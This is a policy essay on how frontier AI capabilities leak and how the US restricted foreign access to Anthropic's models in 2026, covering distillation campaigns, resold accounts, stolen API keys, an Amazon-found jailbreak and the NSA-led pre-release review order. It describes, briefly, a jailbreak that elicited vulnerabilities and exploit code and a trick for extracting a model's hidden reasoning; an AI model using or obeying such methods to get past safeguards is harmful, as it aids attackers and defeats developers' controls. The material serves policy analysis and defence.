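# Preventing Technology Leaks and Espionage as Conditions for Sharing Sensitive AI with Partner Countries

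## What is shared, and how it can leak

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models can find flaws in software, write code to exploit them, and help with research on viruses and toxins. A few companies build such models, and the leading companies are American. Other governments want to use the models, not least to protect their own networks. The United States must therefore decide which partner countries to trust with technology that would do serious harm in a rival's hands, as it has long done with fighter aircraft and intelligence reports.

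The provider country is the one whose government or companies hold the capability and decide whether to share it. The partner country seeks access and has to show that it can protect what it receives. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer's involvement. Most users have only hosted access, in which they send requests over a network and receive only the answers, while the weights stay with the developer.

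The provider fears technology leakage, in which protected technology or know-how reaches someone not allowed to have it, whether by theft, sale, hiring, research or carelessness. In one form of leakage, called diversion, a buyer lawfully receives an item or service and then passes it on to a prohibited user.

### What a provider can share

The least risky thing to share is a model's output, such as a list of flaws it found in widely used software. If someone steals the list from the partner before the software's makers publish repairs, they can use it to break into computers that run the software. The provider cannot take the list back, but it gradually becomes less useful as users install the repairs. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, describes criminals racing to attack users who have not yet installed a published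 repair.

Hosted access with safeguards is the ordinary commercial product. Filters block requests for help with things like weapons or hacking, and the developer monitors accounts for abuse. A partner could lose control of its passwords, its staff's prompts, and the model's answers. The developer can close an account in minutes, and foreign users abruptly lost access to two models in June 2026. Closing an account does not protect answers already given.

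Some users need fewer safeguards because their legitimate work involves much the same questions an attacker would ask, as when a bank tests its own defences. Anthropic therefore offers different levels of access to its strongest models. Mythos is available only to participants in Project Glasswing, a programme for selected organisations, while Fable offers some of the same abilities to the public, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026). Anthropic can shut off an account for either model equally easily, but a thief could do more with a stolen Mythos account in the hours before anyone notices.

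Test access lets a partner's evaluators try a model before its public release. Their notes may record how well it attacks networks and which requests defeat its safeguards. An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, argues that unreleased models are a more valuable target for foreign spy services than anything on public sale. After the provider ends the test, the testers still know what they learned, and the provider cannot recover notes that someone has copied.

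Large amounts of computing power carry a different risk, because no secret changes hands. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and a partner with a data centre full of them can rent them to anybody with a network connection. The partner could lose control over who its customers are. The Beijing developer Moonshot AI rents much of its training capacity and prefers foreign suppliers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter, who told Reuters that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to stretch from six months to twelve or more if it loses those suppliers.

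For years American export controls (legal requirements for government permission before an item, software or know-how goes to a foreign country or person) covered shipping these chips but largely not renting them out. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended the controls to some rentals. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give certain companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulators' measure of chip power. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule applies to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent (the company at the top of a chain of ownership), in China or another restricted country. It also covers chips already installed abroad if their use changes. The provider can therefore withdraw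 permission and refuse the next shipment, but chips already delivered stay in the partner's building.

Weights are the riskiest thing to share. Anyone with a copy of the files can run the model unmonitored and retrain it until the safeguards are gone, and the provider cannot recall the files or find out how many more copies exist. In January 2025 the US government published a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes the rule's terms. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and rescinded it in November 2026.

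### Stolen weights and borrowed accounts

To steal weights, an intruder has to get into the developer's network, or into a partner's data centre that holds a copy, find the files and move them out without setting off an alarm. The American accusations of 2026 concern models' answers, not stolen weights. The publicly known precedents are smaller than a theft of weights. An article in The Cipher Brief describes a 2023 breach of the internal messaging system at OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, which exposed details of system design. It also reports that some experts think commercial security products cannot currently keep a determined state out of a system connected to the internet. The article predates the models of 2026, which have given both attackers and defenders better tools.

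A working login is much easier to get. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's API keys from its software suppliers. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another, and the key works like a password.) The criminals used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, and their requests carried a legitimate customer's credentials the whole time.

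Writing about biology, Anthropic concludes that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the strongest capabilities. That seems right, since filters cannot determine a user's intentions. But vetting also makes each vetted account more worth stealing, so the provider depends on how well the partner's staff guard their access keys.

### Distillation

Distillation is training one model on another model's answers in order to copy its abilities. A developer sends a large set of questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the good answers and trains a weaker "student" model to produce them. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to get smaller ones that cost less to run. The most valuable material is chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes on the way to an answer, because it teaches the student a method as well as a result. Developers restrict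 access to this reasoning, and copiers look for ways around the restrictions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one method, which is to ask the model to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out.

In that February 2026 statement, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it told two US senators that actors linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). By September, Anthropic's count of exchanges in suspected campaigns had reached nearly 200 million.

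The Alibaba totals are large, but they average about 26 exchanges per account per day, and a busy programmer might well send more. The campaign shows up only when someone compares thousands of accounts and finds the same narrow topics, shared payment details and matching hours of activity.

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies say distillation is the core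 of these firms' AI development. For Moonshot alone they list 18 source models, including Claude Fable 5, whose answers they say were used to train Kimi K3. The requests allegedly went through the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, and resellers that strip out identifying data, and switched to another path automatically when one closed.

The warning is detailed, but the agencies publish little of the evidence behind their accusations. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they offer no direct evidence that the Chinese state directed anything; even the state's awareness is an inference. Some details are also odd. The agencies say that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on answers collected between late 2024 and mid-2025, but R1 first appeared in January 2025, and the listed sources include GPT-5 and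 Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that August and September. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but then the collection dates are wrong. One of Moonshot's 18 alleged sources, GPT-oss-20b, is a model whose weights OpenAI gives away. Anthropic offers more concrete grounds for its own attributions, such as request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, though outsiders cannot inspect its logs.

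China's Commerce Ministry said on 9 September that the accusation is baseless and has no legal foundation, in a statement translated in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide, that American firms extensively distil Chinese models, and that Washington is using its security agencies to protect a few companies' commercial interests. It threatened countermeasures if the United States uses the issue to suppress Chinese firms.

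The complaint about double standards has some merit. According to Engadget, Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. Distillation is not illegal in itself, as Reuters notes in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. But the ministry did not address the false identities, stolen payment cards and hidden routing, and the secrecy and scale of the alleged campaigns set them apart from common practice.

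Sources disagree on how much copying has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several. After American developers tightened their defences, Z.AI's next flagship model fell behind schedule, partly as a result, and Moonshot switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models, according to the people who spoke to Reuters for The Business Times. These sources are anonymous, and Moonshot has said that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. Still, the sources' accounts may be the most telling evidence that copying helped, since it is hard to see why better defences would delay a developer that had gained little from it.

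A partner country can become a channel for leaks without anyone breaking into its systems. Some of the material used to train copies of American models comes from middlemen who save their customers' conversations with those models and sell the transcripts, so an official who picks a cheap reseller may unknowingly help train a rival's model. Anthropic argues that a copy can be more dangerous than the original because it is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

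Limiting access to a short list of known users does seem to help. Anthropic has seen distillation campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories against its public models and none against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, though it could have missed an attempt. Defenses against copying can also harm honest users. The three agencies advise developers to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) objects that ordinary customers suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. A foreign ministry that sends bulk requests through a reseller could easily look like a copier, so the partner has its own reason to make its users identifiable.

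### Resale, insiders and open knowledge

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so middlemen called "transfer stations" open accounts under false identities and resell the access. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. In another case, which Anthropic reported in September, a single account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used it to draft, in about an hour, a grant application for poxvirus research at a state-associated laboratory.

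A subsidiary can do the same thing with genuine papers. A parent company in a restricted country sets up a firm in the partner country, and the firm buys as a local customer. US licensing rules for advanced chips cover such purchases based on the firm's ultimate parent. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security reaffirmed this in May 2026 guidance (BIS, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported at the time on whether Chinese AI companies had nonetheless obtained high-end Nvidia processors through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. The rule works only if someone can identify the parent, which depends heavily on the partner country's company records.

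An insider already has authorized access. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets. The equivalent in a partner's ministry would be an official who has a proper login and a security clearance (a formal finding that a person may be trusted with protected information) but is also being paid by someone else. Monitoring designed to catch outsiders would do little to detect this official, whose requests look like normal work.

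Some know-how leaves openly. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a method that anyone can follow for further training one of Alibaba's models. They chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and built 10,750 bilingual training examples. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other records, includes this example. Researchers in partner countries also publish, and evaluators who change jobs take their knowledge of a model's weak points with them, even if they take no files. Providers cannot undo either kind of transfer, and much of it is lawful.

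### What a partner has to show

Providers look for four groups of safeguards. One is leakage controls, the laws and company rules for punishing people who pass on protected technology and tracking where lawfully supplied items end up. These apply mostly to resale, subsidiaries and employees who leave with files. Another is counterintelligence, which means detecting, stopping and deterring spying by foreign states, and requires identifying insiders and hidden owners.

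Secure infrastructure starts with the logins, networks and data centres used to store and access what the partner receives. It also includes critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, telecommunications, health care and payments whose failure would harm the whole country, because a secret can leak through any insecure network that carries it. The last group is managed research, or research security, which aims to stop foreign states from exploiting research while keeping lawful cooperation open. It covers publication and the movement of scientists, where overly strict rules can damage the research that made the partner valuable.

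A government can show a partner its statutes, prosecutions and audit reports, but it cannot report thefts it failed to notice. A clean record could therefore mean either that its defences are excellent or that nobody is looking for leaks. Its best evidence may be in counterintelligence files that it is reluctant to share even with friendly governments. This leaves open the question of what evidence one state can give another that it will keep a secret.

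## The June 2026 cutoff of foreign access to two models

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals everywhere from using two of Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The officials' mistrust stemmed partly from one customer, the South Korean mobile operator SK Telecom. The controls lasted 18 days, and during that time nobody seems to have asked a partner government to show that it could protect secrets.

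### Project Glasswing and its list of members

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers did. Anthropic considered the model too good at hacking for public release. By early June these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

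On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. It looked for organisations whose code many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement does not specify, before it got access. *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) noted that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations. Some named themselves, including SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, which announced on 4 June that it had joined and was still testing the model before using it, according to Yoon's *SKT Joins Anthropic's 'Glasswing'*.

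The White House had also been reviewing the membership. Most of what is publicly known about its review comes from The Washington Post, which relied on two anonymous White House officials. According to *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026), which relays the account, Anthropic submitted a list of 111 organisations some weeks before mid-June, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more had access, but did not name them for several days. Officials eventually discovered that the users included a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China.

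Retellings of the Post's story disagree on which group the carrier was in. Kim puts it on "the list provided by Anthropic", which could mean the 111 organisations that officials had already approved, while the Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* puts it among the later 50. If it was one of the 111, the White House had cleared the company it then objected to. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* adds that the 111 were organisations Anthropic was planning to add, not its whole membership. This fits the other reported figures, since 111 and 50 make 161, which is close to the 150 or so newcomers of 2 June, and adding the original 50 gives roughly the 200 members that Bloomberg reported. These figures do not show which group the carrier was in.

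Wired later identified the company as SK Telecom. *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* (Tom's Hardware) summarises Wired's account, in which the White House asked Anthropic to revoke the carrier's access shortly after the expansion and Anthropic did so immediately. Wired reported that nobody had threatened export controls at that point. Officials quoted by the Post said the administration had been considering controls for weeks. Both accounts could be true if officials discussed controls among themselves without telling Anthropic. But only ten days passed between the expansion and the order, so "weeks" would mean the discussions began before SK Telecom's membership was public.

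### The bypass and the order

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying system with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing members. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards. When they asked the model to read a body of code and fix the flaws in it, it identified vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a Glasswing partner and Anthropic's largest investor, with a total stake that Tom's Hardware puts at about $13 billion. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to administration officials himself.

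Anthropic considered the discovery minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave a Chinese attacker nothing that a Chinese model could not already provide. Anthropic was judging its own product, but about 100 security professionals took a similar view in an open letter, writing that models of the Mythos class are "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic, however, says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. The case for restricting Mythos was therefore stronger than the case for restricting Fable.

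David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side on the record on 13 June. He said that officials told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was not a serious risk and refused to fix it (Albergotti, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). An unnamed official told Axios that the administration had also tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak.

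The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Amodei. Until further notice, Anthropic would need an individual licence before supplying either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", according to the text that News Times (2026) reposted from Bloomberg. The letter also covered "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States that American law treats as exports to their home countries. The order therefore applied to foreign engineers on Anthropic's staff. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which cites Bloomberg.

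The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes the two legal powers Lutnick relied on. A 2018 statute lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it inform a particular company that it needs a licence for specific exports. The second power is much quicker to use because it requires only a private letter.

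In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress asked whether the department had gone through the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 statute requires before it treated the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

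A more basic legal question, raised in an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, is whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt to a model it hosts and receives a reply. If it does not, the government has less power over foreign users of American models than the June order suggests, and partners would depend more on what developers agree to do voluntarily. Anthropic complied with the order, and the controls ended with the question unresolved.

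### Why Anthropic could not filter users by nationality

Anthropic had little choice but to shut down access for everyone, because the order took effect immediately and the company says it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Several reports describe the full shutdown as Anthropic's choice, though, since the order applied only to foreigners.

An online service can usually guess a user's location from the network address, and a payment card gives a further hint, but neither reveals citizenship. A French engineer working in Chicago would appear to be American, and an American on holiday in Paris would appear to be French. Checking passports would not fully solve the problem, because the export regulations do not count lawful permanent residents of the United States as foreign persons. An Indian citizen with a green card could therefore use the models, while an Indian citizen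 on a work visa could not. Albergotti's summary, that only US citizens could have access, leaves out these permanent residents.

Business customers would have been even harder to check, because a company that builds Claude into its own product sends requests on behalf of people Anthropic never deals with. Every such company would have had to check its own users that same evening, and Anthropic faced possible criminal charges if any of them made a mistake. Fable had also been available to hundreds of millions of people.

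Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, says that developers and their customers should now consider internal controls to evaluate users' nationality. Developers could build such checks given time, but doing so would make their services less open. Developers would have to collect identity documents on a huge scale, and that collection would be valuable to a foreign spy service. The middlemen who already open Claude accounts under false identities would presumably submit false documents too. Nationality is also a poor guide to whether a user would pass something to a rival's military, which is what the officials wanted to know.

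### Eighteen days

After the order, Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the Amazon technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. The classifier also makes Fable refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

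Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place on 12 June, it is not obvious why the bypass justified withdrawing the model worldwide.

Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's tests, the Amazon method would score low on the first criterion. It might score higher on the last two,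 since asking a model to fix some code takes no special skill. Anthropic and the White House could easily have disagreed about which of these criteria mattered more.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could now supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex to the letter. Reddie (2026) notes that the exemption covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic describes the group as US organisations. Officials were in effect approving employers instead of sorting people by nationality, so a foreigner at an approved American firm could use the model again, while a security agency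 of an allied government could not.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions. He based the decision on the bureau's evaluation of the diversion risks that the two models "now" presented, according to the announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. The withdrawal came 18 days after the order, a gap that Fortune (2026) rounds to two weeks.

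Foreign members of Glasswing did not get Mythos 5 back that day. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to more domestic and foreign partners. Although no licence requirement remained by then, the government's approval evidently still mattered, which anticipates the more regular arrangement under Executive Order 14409.

### Korean members lose access

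South Korea had four reported members in the June expansion: Samsung Electronics, the chipmaker SK Hynix, SK Telecom, and the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), a government body. *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls* (Hong, 2026) reports that all four lost access about ten days after joining, before they had put the model to practical use, so the immediate damage was probably small. Samsung and KISA lost access even though they had no reported part in the dispute.

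It is not certain which model the Koreans lost. The June expansion offered Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said on 12 June that the order did not affect its other models, so the Koreans should have kept the Preview. They may have been about to move to Mythos 5, Anthropic may have suspended more than it announced, or the press may have confused the versions. Such confusion seems likely in at least some reports, which say SK Telecom had early access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

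South Korea's science ministry said it was "calmly assessing the facts" and was in continuous contact with Anthropic. At a press conference in Seoul on 17 June, Anthropic said it was confident that access would resume within a few days, but avoided commenting specifically on the Korean carrier, according to Shin. Access to Fable took two more weeks to resume. Meanwhile, the Japanese government widened its contacts with OpenAI and Google.

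### The evidence on SK Telecom

SK Telecom does very little business in China. It earned about $1.9 million and had seven employees there in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites the company's annual report. SK Telecom's *FY2024 Audit Report(Consolidated)* (2025) puts total revenue at 17.9 trillion won, or about $13 billion, and treats revenue from outside Korea as immaterial. China therefore accounted for about $1 in every $7,000 of the company's revenue.

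In 2004 SK Telecom formed a joint venture called UNISK with China Unicom, a state-owned carrier. In 2006 it bought $1 billion of China Unicom bonds, which it converted into a stake of about 6.6 per cent and sold in 2009 for $1.3 billion. It still lists an investment in UNISK worth roughly $17 million. The 2009 sale is weak evidence of current ties, and $17 million is a small sum for a company of this size, but the UNISK investment means that SK Telecom still has a business relationship with a Chinese state company.

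The more serious argument concerns SK Telecom's parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have extensive interests in Chinese semiconductors, energy and other industries. The reports do not describe any Chinese holding in SK Telecom itself. The company would pass a check on its ultimate parent, of the kind American chip rules use, because SK Group is South Korean. An official who objects to SK Telecom on these grounds has to believe that Beijing could use the group's Chinese assets as leverage, for instance by threatening a factory's permits unless a sister company cooperates. That is possible, but Beijing could put the same pressure on nearly every large manufacturer in Asia and many in Europe and America.

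This reasoning looks selective. SK Hynix, the same group's semiconductor maker, received Mythos access in the same expansion, but the reported request to revoke access concerned only SK Telecom. Officials may have applied the test inconsistently, or they may have known something about SK Telecom that they have not made public. They may also worry more about a carrier than a chipmaker because other people's communications pass through a carrier's network, though no official has given that explanation.

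SK Telecom denies the allegation. It told a Korean newspaper that the anonymous claims "lack verified facts" and that it has no ties to China. Read literally, the second statement goes too far, given UNISK. *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports a more defensible statement from the company, that there is no basis for considering it linked with China. The other two large Korean carriers also denied involvement. One of them, LG Uplus, uses equipment from China's Huawei in its networks and said it had never applied for Mythos. Anthropic still named SK Telecom among its local partners when it opened its Seoul office on 17 June.

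None of this proves that SK Telecom was safe. The officials who suspected it have published no evidence and will not say what the charge is, so the company cannot easily rebut it.

### Documented reasons and anonymous ones

Freifeld, a Reuters reporter who saw the letter of 12 June, writes that Lutnick justified the cutoff by citing an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models or obtain them through diversion. That wording may not show what prompted him to act, since he had to describe the danger in the terms of the regulation he invoked, which deals specifically with military intelligence users. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

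Sacks publicly blamed the jailbreak and Anthropic's refusal to fix it. The other explanations come from anonymous sources. One official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. A source told Albergotti on 13 June that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos. Two days later, officials described a milder concern to the Post, that Anthropic had given access to a customer the White House considered too close to China. Nobody has publicly shown that anything reached China through SK Telecom.

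Anthropic's spokesperson said the White House did not raise Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. This is compatible with the SK Telecom story, since the request to remove the carrier came earlier. Gizmodo points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns The Washington Post. The Post's report moved some attention from Amazon's tip to Anthropic's customer list, so the ownership may be relevant, though it is not evidence that the report was wrong.

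Neither of the two main explanations, the jailbreak and SK Telecom's access, fits the order very well. American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign criminals can, so barring foreigners was a strange remedy. SK Telecom had already lost its access, so there was no need to cut off other foreign users because of it. Most likely, the jailbreak came when officials already distrusted Anthropic, and Commerce used export controls because they were readily available. The terms on which the controls ended support this reading. Anthropic repaired the safeguard and promised the government earlier access to its models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint testing.

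### What officials examined, and what they did not

The officials looked at a user's corporate family as well as the user. A foreign company that wants this kind of access can expect questions about sister companies it does not control and investments it made twenty years ago. SK Telecom had apparently met Anthropic's security requirements, but that seems to have mattered little to officials in Washington once the question of affiliates came up.

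They also judged Anthropic by how promptly it disclosed its users. According to the Post, taking several days to name the 50 did the company real harm. The delay may have had an ordinary explanation, such as promises of confidentiality to customers, but Anthropic has not publicly given one. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in some of the organisations it admitted, since Samsung and SK Hynix had invested in it. These investments don't show that it vetted the two companies loosely, but they are a good reason for a government not to leave the vetting entirely to the seller.

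South Korea's own protections played almost no part in the cutoff. No account describes American officials asking Seoul to investigate SK Telecom, asking whether Korean law could punish a leak, or consulting the Korean security services about the company. The order made no distinction between countries, and as worded it covered even Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. During the 18 days, no procedure existed for considering South Korea's statutes, prosecution record or counterintelligence files, even if its government had produced them.

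## How the United States now decides who sees a model first

A procedure existed on paper, but officials had not finished it and it made no provision for partner countries. On 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing and ten days before the cutoff, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told federal agencies to set up a way of examining powerful AI models before developers share them with outside partners. By September the White House was also asking developers to keep new models from the British government's testers until American officials had finished examining the models.

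### What the order sets up

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), takes up three pages in the Federal Register, and only Section 3 deals with the release of models. In it, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design the process.

The process begins with a classified benchmark, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the NSA, after consulting White House advisers and CISA, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Only hacking ability matters, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at breaking into networks would not be covered. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes having an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of commercial AI as a significant choice. The NSA has the expertise,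 but it is also very secretive.

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the US government is the first trusted partner. The period ends when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, though press accounts often describe it as 30 days before release. Trump set no minimum period and no rule for what happens if officials want more than 30 days.

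Developers then "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Trump did not define "trusted partner." *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, gives critical infrastructure companies as an example. Elsewhere in the order, Trump asks agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. All of these are American, and the order does not mention allies or foreign governments, so it has no criteria a country could meet and no way for a country to apply.

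It does contain a few safeguards, which apply to the US government. Federal agencies may hold a developer's unreleased model only under "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and use. A country sharing a model would want similar safeguards from a partner. The concern behind these rules is reasonable, since the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

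### The unpublished framework

The details were to go into a "voluntary framework" due on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete, but the White House would not reveal its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went over it with industry staff. Three people familiar with the discussions said only participating companies would get the details, which would leave American allies guessing, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

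Few details have become public since. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), the review covers only closed models. If so, a developer that publishes a model's weights avoids the review, even though nobody can recall published weights. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted its new Astra model, and he called the process "productive".

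Outsiders have tried to get the framework's text. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter in which more than 25 organisations on the left and right told the White House that secrecy favours the big laboratories that have seen the framework over smaller and open-source developers, most of whom have not. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal agencies for the unclassified parts, including the rules on who gets access to models. It also reports the White House's reply that tests related to national security may contain classified information. That is a fair point about the tests, but a spokesperson added that officials were not going to "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified, so classification does not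 explain all of the secrecy.

Protect Democracy had asked for disclosure by 30 September. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrats in Congress were still pressing for answers on 6 October. A week later the framework was still secret, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unknown whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

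The administration has been more open about a separate agreement with developers, its AI accord. After a meeting with six signatory companies on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These commitments concern the companies' control over their own models, and the announcement, as CNA reported it, does not cover access for other countries.

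### Voluntary review or licensing

Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. Adam Conner, who wrote the October article on the framework's open questions, had already argued that the government was running a licensing system in practice. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, he argues that officials now set the standard a model must meet, decide who gets it early and choose when the public can have it, all without a statute.

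His best evidence is the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June, but it described the partners as a group "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that officials saw the list without approving it. Altman called the limited launch "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had consented to a broad release.

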